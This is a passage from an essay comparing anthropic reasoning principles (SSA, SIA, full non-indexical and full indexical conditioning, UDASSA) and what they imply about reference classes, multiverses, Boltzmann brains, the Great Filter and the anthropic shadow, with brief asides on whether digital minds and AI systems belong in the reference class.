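Bostrom thinks there may be no uniquely correct reference class, and he compares choosing one to choosing a prior. Most Bayesians accept that reasonable people can start with somewhat different priors, and nobody concludes from this that science is arbitrary. Inferring from our observations that the moon is smaller than the Earth requires a suitable prior, but every reasonable person has one. Bostrom suggests that an anthropic argument is likewise scientifically rigorous to the extent that it works for every reference class a reasonable person could use.

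By this test, the argument that we are not freak observers is very strong, because it needs a reference class only slightly wider than the narrowest. The doomsday argument is weak because it needs a class that includes people in the far future, whose beliefs and concerns may be very different from ours. It is therefore persuasive only to those who already accept such a broad class.

Carlsmith agrees that comparing reference classes to priors makes them seem more respectable. But he replies that a theory is worse if it needs a second subjective ingredient, particularly one whose meaning nobody can explain. It isn't clear what fact or attitude a reference class represents, whereas a prior represents how plausible you find each possible world before you look at the evidence.

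The comparison has another weakness. People with different priors tend to converge as evidence accumulates because they agree on how probable each piece of evidence is on each hypothesis, but people with different reference classes disagree about those probabilities. Joe and a critic who uses a narrower class can have the same prior and the same evidence and still give credences of 99.9% and 10%, and more evidence of the same kind may not bring them closer.

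### Wales and the United States

Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference-class problem is only apparent. Their method is called full indexical conditioning (FIC), a name that Neal had suggested in passing for an alternative to FNC. An imaginary reasoner called Alice conditions on the fact that someone with exactly her memories exists, and also on the fact that she is the one selected from the reference class:

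P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists).

FNC uses the first factor, and the second comes from SSA. Brewer and colleagues compare the selection, which is not a physical event, to running a simulation that, if any beings arise in it, gives you the details of one at random.

In their main example, Alice was born in Wales and has spent her life in a jail cell. She has read about Wales and the United States but has no idea how many people live in either. Each Welsh person has the same tiny chance, ε, of having her exact memories, so the likelihood is

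(N_Wales × ε) × 1 / (N_Wales + N_USA).

The probability that Alice would find herself Welsh is proportional to the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population. If she began by treating every share as equally likely, learning that she is Welsh raises her credence that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4.

If we widen the class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood becomes the Welsh share of that larger population. This share is the UK's share of the total multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK. Alice's birth is evidence that both are high, so it still favors a high Welsh share of the UK. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of class seems to matter only because people write the problem in terms of population sizes instead of proportions, and that any class will do if it is large enough for the question. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016)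 had made a similar claim, that having several possible reference classes is harmless as long as one selects them without bias.

Brewer and colleagues concede that a class can be too small. If Alice wants to know what share of the UK is Welsh, her class must include at least everyone in the UK. If the class contains only Alice, the denominator disappears, FIC becomes FNC, and she can end up reasoning like the presumptuous philosopher.

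The algebra is correct, but it does not show that different classes lead to the same credences. You can estimate each share separately only if your priors for them are independent. Otherwise, the result for one share includes an extra term that depends on the others, as the paper's appendix shows.

The priors are not independent in the doomsday argument. Suppose the total number of humans is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, the usual figures, and there are also 200 quadrillion other observers, whose number doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. If the class is all humans, your birth rank is 1,000 times more probable on the smaller total. If the class is all observers, the probability of being this particular one is 1 in 200.0002 quadrillion on the smaller total and 1 in 200.2 quadrillion on the larger, a ratio of only 1.001. A 10% credence in the smaller total therefore rises to 99%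 if the class is all humans, but stays at about 10% if it is all observers. Both classes contain every human, so both should be large enough for a question about how many humans there will be.

Brewer and colleagues discuss a similar pair of classes, *Homo sapiens* and the genus *Homo*, and say that the two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. But this factor depends on the share of the genus that is *Homo sapiens*, which grows with the number of future humans, so it isn't constant when you are estimating that number.

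They could reply that someone who uses the smaller class has already taken account of being human, and should therefore start from a different prior, one that would make the two calculations agree. But to find that prior you need to know who else you might have been, which is the original question about the reference class. The method does show that enlarging the class is harmless when it leaves the shares you care about independent of everything else, but it can't be used to decide whom to include when the number of other members depends on the hypothesis.

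Joe's problem also remains. Someone with his memories exists whatever the digit is, and the chance that he is the one selected is 1 if the digit is 0 and 1 in 10,001 otherwise. FIC therefore gives him a 99.9% credence that the digit is 0, as SSA does. A class containing only Joe would return his credence to 10%, but Brewer and colleagues regard a class of one as a mistake. Because Joe's question is about a digit rather than a population, it is hard to see what would make a class large enough for it.

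### Digital descendants

Brewer and colleagues say that we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether large language models, dogs or ants are conscious. This may be true for questions about life on other planets, but the number of AI systems depends heavily on what happens to humanity. Whether AI systems belong in the reference class humans use therefore affects what the doomsday argument predicts.

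Consider three futures. In the first, humanity dies out after 200 billion births and leaves no successors. In the second, digital minds follow 200 billion biological humans and bring the total to 200 trillion. In the third, there are 200 trillion biological humans and no digital minds. Suppose ordinary evidence gives them credences of 10%, 45% and 45%.

| Future | Ordinary evidence | SSA, biological humans only | SSA, humans and digital minds |
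|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 10% | 18% | 99.1% |
| Digital successors | 45% | 82% | 0.4% |
| Biological expansion | 45% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If only biological humans count, the doomsday argument is evidence against there being many future biological births. "Doomsday" then means the end of such births, most likely because digital minds take over from us. Leaving AI systems out of the class therefore raises the credence that they will succeed us from 45% to 82%. If digital minds count too, "doomsday" means that there will be few minds of either kind, and extinction without successors becomes almost certain. Under SIA, the credences stay as they were on ordinary evidence, provided you can tell that you are biological.

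Neither class has clear boundaries. Neal points out that if our descendants colonize the galaxy only after they have started putting computers in their brains, the implants might exclude them from the class. The doomsday argument would then give no reason to doubt that they will colonize it. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom says that future minds may run on very different neural or computational structures, and he thinks that putting them all in our class would be a very strong assumption. He concludes that the argument is more persuasive against a future full of people in states very like our own than against one in which humans survive in some other form, so "doomsday" could just mean that minds will change a great deal.

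Whether we count observers or observer-moments also matters here. *The Doomsday Argument* notes that humanity could survive for millions of years with a total of only a few hundred billion births if lives became much longer. But if we count moments, a few digital minds that ran for millions of years could have more of them than all the humans who have ever lived, so a small number of very long lives would be as improbable as a large number of short ones.

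*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if technological civilizations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer might be more likely to be artificial than biological. A biological observer who accepts SSA and includes machines in the reference class should treat being biological as evidence that civilizations do not commonly build such machines. If 99.9% of observers would be artificial under one hypothesis and none under another, being biological favours the second by a factor of 1,000.

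Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, makes this argument explicitly, using a class of all conscious observers. Animals greatly outnumber humans, so with this class it is surprising that you are human. Pereira therefore weights each observer-moment by how much conscious experience it contains. A human moment might count for far more than a mouse's, so humans could account for more experience than animals despite being fewer, just as oceans cover more of the Earth than countries do despite being fewer. A superintelligent AI would presumably count for far more than a human. If we built one such system we would probably build many, and they would then account for most of the experience there ever is. It would then be surprising to find yourself a human, so Pereira concludes that we probably won't build any.

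The argument depends heavily on these weights. Pereira introduces them so that humans count as typical, and admits that nobody knows whether human experience outweighs that of all other animals. If it doesn't, humans are already atypical, and a future full of AI systems would only make them atypical in one more way. The argument also applies only to conscious AI systems. A superintelligent system with no experiences would add nothing to the reference class, so the argument gives no reason to think that nobody will build one.

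## What each assumption says about the size and contents of the universe

In cosmology, unlike in the jacket case and the doomsday argument, some possible worlds contain nobody. You can't be in such a world, so SIA gives it a weight of zero. The SSA formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, and the natural convention is to treat that as zero too. With this convention, your existence is evidence, even under SSA, against any theory on which the universe would probably have been empty.

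### Fine-tuning and the multiverse

Some constants of nature apparently had to fall within very narrow ranges for life to be possible. Life was extremely unlikely if there is only one universe and its constants took random values, but it was likely to appear somewhere if there are a great many universes with different constants. Many physicists and philosophers therefore regard this "fine-tuning" as evidence for a multiverse.

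The philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1987 that this is a gambler's mistake, like seeing a pair of dice land on double six and concluding that there have probably been many rolls that evening. Other rolls don't make a double six any more likely on this one. Roger White developed the objection in 2000, arguing that other universes don't make it any more likely that *this* universe has life. They do make it more likely that some universe has life, but White says we can't rely on that weaker fact when we know the more specific one, that ours does. Similarly, learning that somebody is sick may be some evidence that Adam got drunk last night, but not if you know that the sick person is you.

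Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, agree that we must use the specific fact that this universe has life, but say it isn't obvious that the probability of this fact is independent of the number of universes. Suppose each universe has a number stamped on the outside, where its inhabitants can't see it. The chance that Universe One has life may be the same however many others there are. But someone in Universe One doesn't know that "this universe" is Universe One, so knowing that chance doesn't settle what credence they should have had in "this universe has life".

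White later restated the objection in the first person, so Isaacs and colleagues ask what the rules for self-locating evidence imply about the claim "I am in a universe with life". They compare SSA and SIA with a third rule, compartmentalized conditionalization. Like full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), this rule uses only the fact that somebody has your evidence.

In one toy model, there is either one universe, with a prior of 2/3, or four, with a prior of 1/3. Each universe is a single room, equally likely to be black, white, red or green, with a one in ten chance of having an occupant. You find yourself in a black room. Under SSA, the expected share of people who see black is 1/4 on both hypotheses, so the colour makes no difference. But the chance that anyone exists at all is 0.1 with one universe and 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, with four. This raises the odds on four universes by a factor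 of 3.4, and your credence goes from 33% to 63%. Under SIA, you compare the expected numbers of people in black rooms. Four universes have four times as many, so your credence rises to 67%.

| Factor by which the odds on four universes rise | Every universe has an occupant | One in ten has an occupant |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 | 3.4 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 2.7 | 3.8 |

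All three rules support the multiverse when life is rare, but for different reasons. Under SSA, the support depends entirely on life being rare. Under SIA, it comes from four universes having four times as many expected people you might be as one universe. That ratio is the same whether life is rare or guaranteed, because rare life lowers both expected numbers by the same proportion. White noticed that fine-tuning doesn't strengthen an argument of this kind, but wrongly thought it would weaken the argument, since each extra universe adds fewer people when life is rare.

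Compartmentalized conditionalization and SIA both favour a multiverse even without fine-tuning, and almost any experience will do as evidence. Suppose you start with a credence of one in a million that there are 10^100 universes instead of one, and then read a 410-page book of random letters. There are more than 10^4000 possible books like this, so it was very unlikely that anybody would ever read this one, but almost 10^100 times more likely in the multiverse. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, you should now give the multiverse odds of about 10^94 to 1. A history of the Napoleonic wars would have much the same effect. SIA also multiplies the odds by 10^100, whatever you read. SSA doesn't, because a multiverse also increases the number of people reading other books, in the same proportion.

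Isaacs and colleagues also prove that the rules' agreement about fine-tuning is no accident. Any rule will favour a multiverse if it meets these conditions:

1. Before you consider any evidence, each universe has the same probability of being one way or another, independently of the other universes and of how many there are.
2. Universes that are exact duplicates provide their inhabitants with the same evidence.
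3. If two worlds contain the same evidence, the rule leaves their relative odds alone. Adding an empty universe to a world therefore makes no difference.
4. You are certain that at least one observer exists.

Let p be the probability that a single universe contains any observers. According to the first theorem, your evidence raises the odds of n universes against one, for any n greater than 1 and less than 1/p. For example, if n is 2 and p is 1/10, the chance that exactly one universe has observers is 0.1 with one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 with two. Once you rule out empty worlds, the single-universe hypothesis keeps 10% of its prior weight. By the third condition, the two-universe hypothesis keeps at least 18% of its own on the same scale, so its odds against the single-universe hypothesis rise by a factor of at least 1.8.

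The second theorem removes the upper limit on n, but also requires that if every universe were certain to have observers, your evidence would not favour there being only one universe. SSA can violate this condition. If our universe has surprisingly few inhabitants for an inhabited universe, we would be a smaller share of all observers in a multiverse than if ours were the only universe, because crowded universes would contain most of the multiverse's observers.

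The first condition is the easiest to doubt. Someone might give some credence to a God who insists on at least one inhabited universe but doesn't care how many universes there are. A lone universe would then be much more likely to have life than a typical universe in a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues call the condition an idealization for this reason. The theorems also leave open how probable a multiverse was to begin with.

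*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, a reply to Isaacs and colleagues, defends White by splitting "I exist in a fine-tuned universe" into three facts: you exist, this universe exists, and this universe is fine-tuned. Following Draper, Draper and Pust, it reads White as taking our universe's existence for granted and asking only what its fine-tuning adds. The reply models "this universe" as referring to different things for people in different positions. The probability that "this universe is fine-tuned" is true depends on the position, and your credence is a weighted average of these probabilities. The reply argues that at least one plausible model of this kind supports White.

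Taking the existence of this universe for granted may save White's claim about fine-tuning, but it is less effective against belief in a multiverse. That belief should depend on all of the facts, including the existence of this universe. If together they favour a multiverse, taking one of them for granted only changes which fact counts as the evidence.

A broader objection is that our existence can't be evidence for anything, because we already knew about it and a known fact has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects this with ordinary examples. For instance, our existence is excellent evidence that no asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, even though we already knew that we exist.

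### How common life is

Similar calculations apply to planets. Brewer and colleagues suppose that there are N sites where life could arise. Life appears at each site with probability θ, life that appears gives rise to conscious observers with probability φ, and an observer has your exact memories with a tiny probability ε. Under FNC, the likelihood is the probability that someone with your memories exists, which is about N × θ × φ × ε.

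θ is uncertain by many powers of ten, so Brewer and colleagues use a prior that makes every tenfold range equally likely, down to a very small lower limit. This prior is proportional to 1/θ and the likelihood is proportional to θ, so they cancel, and the posterior is uniform from almost 0 to 1. That gives a credence of 99.9% that θ is greater than 0.001. If the lower limit is 10^-30, the prior credence was only 10%. A prisoner who had never seen the sky could do this calculation and conclude that the Milky Way almost certainly has many planets with life. Brewer and colleagues regard this as the same mistake the presumptuous philosopher makes.

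Their own rule, full indexical conditioning, also includes the probability that you are the observer selected. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them has your memories is ε × M, and the chance that this one is selected is 1/M. M cancels, leaving ε as long as there is at least one observer. The likelihood is therefore

ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)^N],

which is ε times the probability that observers arise somewhere. It levels off once θφ is well above 1/N, so your existence counts only against values so low that there would probably have been no observers anywhere. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class is all observers.

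How much you learn about life from this depends on the number of sites. Suppose the lower limit is still 10^-30 and, for simplicity, that life always leads to observers. With a million sites, the figure Brewer and colleagues use as an illustration, the credence that θ is above 0.001 rises from 10% to 48%, because your existence nearly rules out values far below one in a million. With 10^20 sites, it rises only to 15%.

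SIA and FNC lead to the same conclusion about how common life is. If the universe is finite, someone who accepts SIA should be confident that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems, even after taking into account that we have met no aliens. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, consider this confidence absurd. They object to near-certainty that life is common when we know so little about how hard it is for life to evolve, not to the hypothesis itself.

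But SSA also lets people draw conclusions about aliens without looking for them. The physicist Sean Carroll imagines two theories that differ only over whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. If the only other observers are ten billion humans, SSA favours the theory without lizards by about 1,000 to 1. Carroll thinks we have too little information to choose between the two theories.

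Dorr and Arntzenius defend SSA's answer with a case about DNA. Suppose two theories agree about how often creatures like us evolve with two types of DNA base pair, as we have. On the second theory, similar creatures with three or more types are 10,000 times as common. If we had known about both theories before anyone examined human DNA, discovering that ours has two types would have been strong evidence for the first. The order in which we learn facts shouldn't matter, so facts we have always known, such as that we have five toes on each foot or are not lizards, should count as evidence in the same way.

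As with the red jacket, the odds shift just as much under SIA as under SSA, but under SIA they start at about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the second theory and end up even. The example therefore doesn't show which rule is right.

### Infinite worlds

Suppose you give some credence, however small, to a universe that contains infinitely many people in your epistemic situation. SIA gives that universe infinite weight and any finite universe only finite weight. SIA therefore implies that you should be certain the universe is infinite, and that no observation could change your mind.

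SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite, which is harder to accept because SIA gives you no way to compare infinite universes. Suppose God tosses a coin and presses a button once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. If each press creates one copy of you, SIA gives a credence of 1/3 in heads. If each press creates infinitely many copies, the total is the same infinite number either way, and the formula gives no answer. The problem of freak observers also returns, because in an infinite universe infinitely many people read 2.7 kelvin off an instrument whatever the true temperature is.

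SSA gives an infinite universe no automatic advantage and can put it at an infinite disadvantage. Suppose you knew that you were the trillionth observer ever to exist. In an infinite universe, you would be one member of an infinite class and your share of it would be zero, so under SSA you should be certain that the universe is finite. If you know less about your position, n and N may both be infinite, and SSA requires a definition of the share n/N.

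For finite worlds, Dorr and Arntzenius use a version of SSA based on the share of all observers' time that is spent in your situation. They extend it to infinite worlds by taking limits. In one example, black and white houses cover an infinite plain like the squares of a chessboard, with one person locked in each. If you count the people in larger and larger circles, the proportion in black houses approaches 1/2. That seems the right credence in being in a black house for someone who can't see the colour of their house.

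One could object that the answer depends on the order in which you count. There are infinitely many houses of each colour, so you could list one black house, then two white ones, then another black one, and so on, without leaving any out. By that count, a third of the people live in black houses. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that such a list has to jump around the plain in ever larger leaps and takes much longer to describe than a series of circles. Since they think reasonable priors favour simple theories, they are willing to favour simple ways of counting too.

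Sometimes there is more than one simple way to count. For example, houses might stand along an infinite road, 100 metres apart to the west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. If you count outwards by distance, 100 out of every 101 people live in the west. If you add the same number of houses on each side at every step, half the people live in the west. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging the answers, giving simpler methods more weight. With equal weights, your credence that you live in the west would be about 75%.

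Averaging gives definite probabilities, but reasonable people could weight the methods differently, just as they could choose different reference classes. Cosmologists face a harder version of the question, called the measure problem, because spacetime in relativity has no useful equivalent of a series of expanding circles. Even a single region of the most similar kind can contain infinitely many observers.

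### Weighting observers by simplicity

A proposal called UDASSA applies the preference for simplicity to observers. The programmer Wei Dai originated the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s but has since rejected it. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, also developed it. UD stands for the universal distribution, a prior that gives a string of data more probability the shorter the programs that produce it. ASSA stands for the absolute self-selection assumption, under which you apply this prior to your own observations. Supporters usually assume that the shortest program for your observations first describes a universe and then specifies where in it to find you. If two people have identical experiences, you are then more likely to be the one whose location has the shorter description.

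Suppose identical people occupy rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the shortest way to specify a person is to give their room number in binary. Suppose also that each extra digit divides a person's weight by three. There is one number with one digit, there are two with two digits and four with three, so the total weight is

1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + …,

which adds up to 1 even if there are infinitely many rooms. The first million rooms have more than 99.9% of this weight. An infinite world therefore has almost no advantage over a world with a million people, and you can still compare one infinite world with another. For the same reason, extra observers would no longer give the presumptuous philosopher such extreme odds.

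The drawback is that you must treat identical people as unequally likely to be you. In the example, you are three times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 2, because 2 takes two digits in binary. Suppose you wake once in each room, with no memory of the other waking, and each time someone offers you a bet that pays $30 if you are in room 1 and costs you $70 if you are in room 2. At a credence of 75% in room 1, the bet is worth $5, so you accept it both times and are certain to lose $40 overall. It is hard to see why a short room number should make someone more likely to be you. A gentler penalty for long descriptions would make the probabilities less unequal, but it would also restore more of the presumptuous philosopher's confidence.

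UDASSA also rarely gives a clear answer in practice, so claims about what it implies are still mostly guesses. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody knows what the shortest program for a person's observations would look like. It might locate people by room number, by physical size or by something nobody has thought of. If it picked someone at random from a class of observers, UDASSA would behave much like SSA.

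### Boltzmann brains

Some supporters of UDASSA hope that it will also solve the problem of Boltzmann brains, observers produced by random fluctuations, because locating one might take a very long program. Current cosmology makes the problem hard to avoid. On the standard model, if empty space is perfectly stable, the universe will expand forever and approach a nearly empty state with a tiny but non-zero temperature. Heat fluctuations in that state would almost never produce a brain, but with unlimited time they would produce more brains than evolution did.

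Dorr and Arntzenius compare a theory that predicts Boltzmann brains with a similar theory on which something prevents them. Suppose both theories predict 10^20 evolved observers, one of whom is in your epistemic situation. The first theory also predicts 10^40 Boltzmann brains, 1,000 of which are in your situation by chance. Under SIA, the odds are 1,001 to 1 in favour of the first theory, and if that theory is true, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Under SSA with all observers in the reference class, the odds are about 10^17 to 1 against the first theory, because nearly all Boltzmann brains have brief, chaotic experiences and your orderly ones would be extremely unusual.

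In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) defend the Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, which uses a much narrower class. You imagine a very long list of complete universes in which each possible universe appears in proportion to its probability under a given theory. You then find every moment in the life of any observer in these universes when their beliefs about themselves and their surroundings exactly match your current beliefs about yourself and yours. You make predictions as if your present moment had been picked at random from these moments.

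In one example, a theory gives universe A a probability of 1/3 and universe B a probability of 2/3. A contains one person in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. B contains two, one of whom will. A list of 300 universes should include about 100 of A and 200 of B. These would contain about 500 people in your state, 300 of whom will have a heart attack, so your credence that you will have one should be 60%. If you weighted the universes by their probabilities alone, you would get 67%.

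The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argued that it is a fallacy to reason as though a physical process had selected us at random. Azhar and colleagues answer with a thought experiment about cloning. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping person and puts them in rooms numbered in the order of their creation. Each copy also gets a number from 1 to 5 by lottery. The copies then bet on both numbers, winning $10 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. If every copy then goes through the same procedure, for 100 rounds in all, 99.77% of the final copies come out ahead on their creation numbers, and exactly the same proportion come out ahead on their lottery numbers. Nobody could tell from the results which numbers came from the lottery. This reply is persuasive, but it supports only an even split of probability among people who exist, which defenders of SSA and SIA both accept.

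Within a single theory, the principle weights each universe by its probability times the number of observers in your state, which is the SIA formula. But Azhar and colleagues refuse to favour one theory over another because it has more observers, and they call the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion absurd. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as one theory. If a single theory says that a random event made the universe small or large with equal probability, and the large version has a trillion times as many people in your state, you should be almost certain that the universe is large. If instead one theory predicts the small universe and another, equally plausible theory predicts the large one, the odds stay at 1:1. Azhar and colleagues could reply that a theory fixes its own probabilities, whereas there are no firm rules for choosing priors between theories. Even so, a factor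 of a trillion is a large difference to base on whether the uncertainty is within a theory or between theories.

Azhar and colleagues base their argument against Boltzmann brains on whether science is possible. Let T1 be a theory on which everyone in your state evolved normally, and T2 a theory on which all but one in a billion are Boltzmann brains. If you start with equal credence in each, your credence should be 50% that T1 is true and you evolved, almost 50% that T2 is true and you are a Boltzmann brain, and only one in two billion that T2 is true and you evolved. A Boltzmann brain's memories come from random arrangements of atoms, so it has no reason to trust them, or the physics that led it to T2. They conclude that T2 is useless to science even if it is true. Carroll had reached a similar conclusion, calling such theories "cognitively unstable".

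The argument gives you a reason not to work on T2, but your credence in T2 is still 50%. You might try to lower that credence by waiting a moment, since nearly all Boltzmann brains in your state would find their surroundings dissolving. The physicist Don Page argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule such theories out. Azhar and colleagues doubt this, because the reasoning seems to require that even a Boltzmann brain could follow and check it.

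SSA with a broad reference class gives a more decisive answer, because the vast number of brains with chaotic experiences counts heavily against T2. The principle of self-locating indifference excludes those brains from the class, so your orderly experience is no evidence against them. Azhar and colleagues chose the narrow class to avoid arbitrary decisions, such as whether to include Neanderthals, but with this choice they lose the strongest evidence that we are not Boltzmann brains.

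## What each assumption says about extinction risk

SIA cancels the doomsday argument when every possible history contains exactly one person with your birth rank, which leaves only the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids. But if hypotheses about our future also differ in how many civilizations have reached our stage, SIA can favour an early end by a very large factor.

### The Great Filter

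Humanity seems to have a reasonable chance of spreading through space, yet the space near us looks dead. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) concluded in *The Great Filter* that something must stop almost all dead matter from giving rise to a civilization that spreads. This obstacle, the Great Filter, could lie behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilizations like ours nearly always fail.

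In *Beware future filters*, Hanson puts the filter at a factor of 10^20 or more, because we can see over 10^20 stars that are billions of years old and none has produced a visible interstellar civilization. He measures the filter in powers of ten, so a tenth of it is a factor of 100. If even that much lies ahead of us, our chance of spreading to other stars is below 1%.

In *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010), Katja Grace argued that SIA puts most of the filter ahead of us. Her example has three planets and three stages of development. We are at the middle stage, and exactly one planet reaches the last stage in every case. The filter is equally likely to come before the first stage, just before ours or just after ours. Only one planet reaches our stage in the first two cases, but all three do in the third. SIA therefore triples the weight of the third case, which raises the probability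 that the filter is ahead of us from 1/3 to 3/5.

The effect is much larger when there are more planets. Suppose you think these two hypotheses are equally likely:

| Out of every billion planets | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Number that reach our stage | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Number that go on to spread | 1 | 1 |

The sky would look equally empty whether the filter is early or late. But a million times as many civilizations reach our stage if the filter is late, and ours could be any of them, so SIA favours the late filter by a million to one. Your credence that our civilization will spread falls from about 50% to about two in a million. Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) gives almost the same answer, provided exact duplicates of you are unlikely.

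Under SSA, the result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people in civilizations at our stage, everyone in it is in your situation. Your credences then stay at 50%, as long as the universe has enough planets to make such a civilization practically certain on both hypotheses.

The reference class can also include the descendants of the civilizations that spread. If each of these civilizations eventually has a trillion times as many people as a civilization at our stage, descendants make up nearly the whole class on both hypotheses. But the share of people at our stage is about a million times larger if the filter is late, so SSA favours the late filter by almost a million to one, as SIA does.

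Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* why SIA doesn't cancel this shift. Under SSA, a world gains weight if it has fewer people you know you are not, or more people you might be. In the doomsday argument, only the number of people you know you are not varies, and SIA cancels the effect exactly. In the filter argument, the number of people you might be varies too. If descendants outnumber people at our stage by only 1,000 to 1, for example, SSA favours the late filter by 1,000 to 1. The late-filter world also has 1,000 times as many people in total, so adding SIA multiplies the odds by another 1,000.

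Grace (2010), in her thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, concludes that SIA and FNC reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA gives different results with some parameters. Her summary of the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, traces these differences to the reference class. If the class includes our descendants, SSA favours large filters between us and them. If it includes earlier creatures, SSA favours small filters between them and us, because a large one would make our stage a smaller share of the class.

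### Ways around a late filter

SIA makes a late filter more probable by the same reasoning that leads the presumptuous philosopher to favor a larger universe. Anyone who rejects that reasoning in physics therefore has grounds to reject it here, but someone who accepts it needs a different objection to the conclusion that the filter is late.

The two hypotheses may not deserve equal priors. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites an estimate by Sandberg and colleagues that our uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 powers of ten. An early filter would then be no surprise, and the absence of visible alien civilizations would be only weak evidence for a late one. This is a good reply for someone who doesn't accept SIA. Under SIA, however, a hypothesis on which life begins a million times less often also has its weight cut by a factor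 of a million, so a generous prior for an extreme early filter does little to weaken the case for a late one.

Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and an empty sky is evidence only about civilizations that arose early enough for us to see the results. If many civilizations reached our stage at about the same time as we did, they might all still be about to spread. The objection weakens Grace's argument only if civilizations were much rarer in the past. If they were already common a few million years ago, some should have spread by now.

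According to *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, SIA favours roughly the highest density of civilizations that doesn't make it too unlikely for us to see no others. That density is low if most civilizations spread and become visible, and much higher if almost none do.

Simulations could remove almost all of the shift. Suppose every civilization that spreads runs a trillion simulations of civilizations at our stage, and the people in them cannot tell that they are simulated. For every billion planets, there are then a trillion and one civilizations you might be in if the filter is early, and a trillion and one million if it is late. These numbers are almost equal, so SIA leaves the odds close to 1:1. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* also reports that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. But avoiding the shift this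 way requires you to believe that you are almost certainly in a simulation.

A late filter could be something other than extinction. A world government that permanently prevented anyone from leaving would also explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. Hanson lists this possibility along with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, hostile aliens and slow-spreading self-replicating machines. A catastrophe that killed only humans might not be enough to act as the filter, because other primates or mammals could later evolve intelligence.

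Hanson, crediting Grace, argues that an unfriendly AI that killed its makers and then spread through space can't explain why we see nothing, because it would be as visible as a civilization that spread. A commenter on Grace's summary concludes that SIA should make people worry less about AI relative to other dangers. This holds for an AI that expands, but an AI that destroyed its makers and then stayed on its planet or broke down could still be a filter. In the example above, if the filter is late, only one in a million civilizations at our stage produces anything that spreads. SIA therefore makes a takeover by an expanding AI about as unlikely as humans spreading through space.

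Hanson says that Grace's argument drastically raised his estimate of existential risk, but ordinary evidence still leads him to think most of the filter is probably behind us. Extrapolating from smaller wars and pandemics suggests that a disaster could kill half of humanity but is much less likely to kill everyone. It is also hard to name a danger that would stop 999,999 of every million civilizations.

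### Does survival hide the danger?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that Earth's history makes the world look safer than it is, because nobody can find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented them from existing.

They illustrate this with supervolcanoes. Suppose the chance of a huge eruption in any period of a million years is 1/2, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Given that humanity survived a particular period, the probability that it contained an eruption is

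(1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 1/11.

The true chance is 5.5 times higher than this. The ratio grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply the argument to asteroids, nearby supernovae and solar flares as well as volcanoes.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record isn't biased in this way. Suppose Jack knows that life survives each eruption with probability q, and he wants to estimate p, the chance of an eruption in each period. He finds k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal. The probability of any particular sequence like this is

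p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k.

The factor q^k is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect Jack's estimate. He should reason as he would about a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses. If n is large, he should be confident that p is close to k/n.

An example shows what is wrong with the 5.5. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, q is 1/10, and he is comparing a rate of 1/2 with a rate of 1/11. The survival of life through all 11 periods favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Given that life survived, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Thomas accuses Ćirković and colleagues of neglecting the evidence from survival, which outweighs the effect they describe.

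Thomas argues that Jack should treat Earth's survival as evidence of a low eruption rate, even though Jack could not have observed anything else. Suppose Jill lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She learns the same history as Jack, and she should plainly treat Earth's survival as evidence of a low eruption rate. If their evidence differs only in that one knows "I am Jack" and the other knows "I am Jill", it is hard to see how that difference could bear on volcanoes.

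The fishing-net example is therefore a poor guide, because the survival of life on Earth depends on how often eruptions happen, whereas the size of the holes in a net usually has nothing to do with which fish are in the lake. Thomas makes the same reply to a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival favour an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million over a risk of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. How long humans took to become able to study their past doesn't change that ratio.

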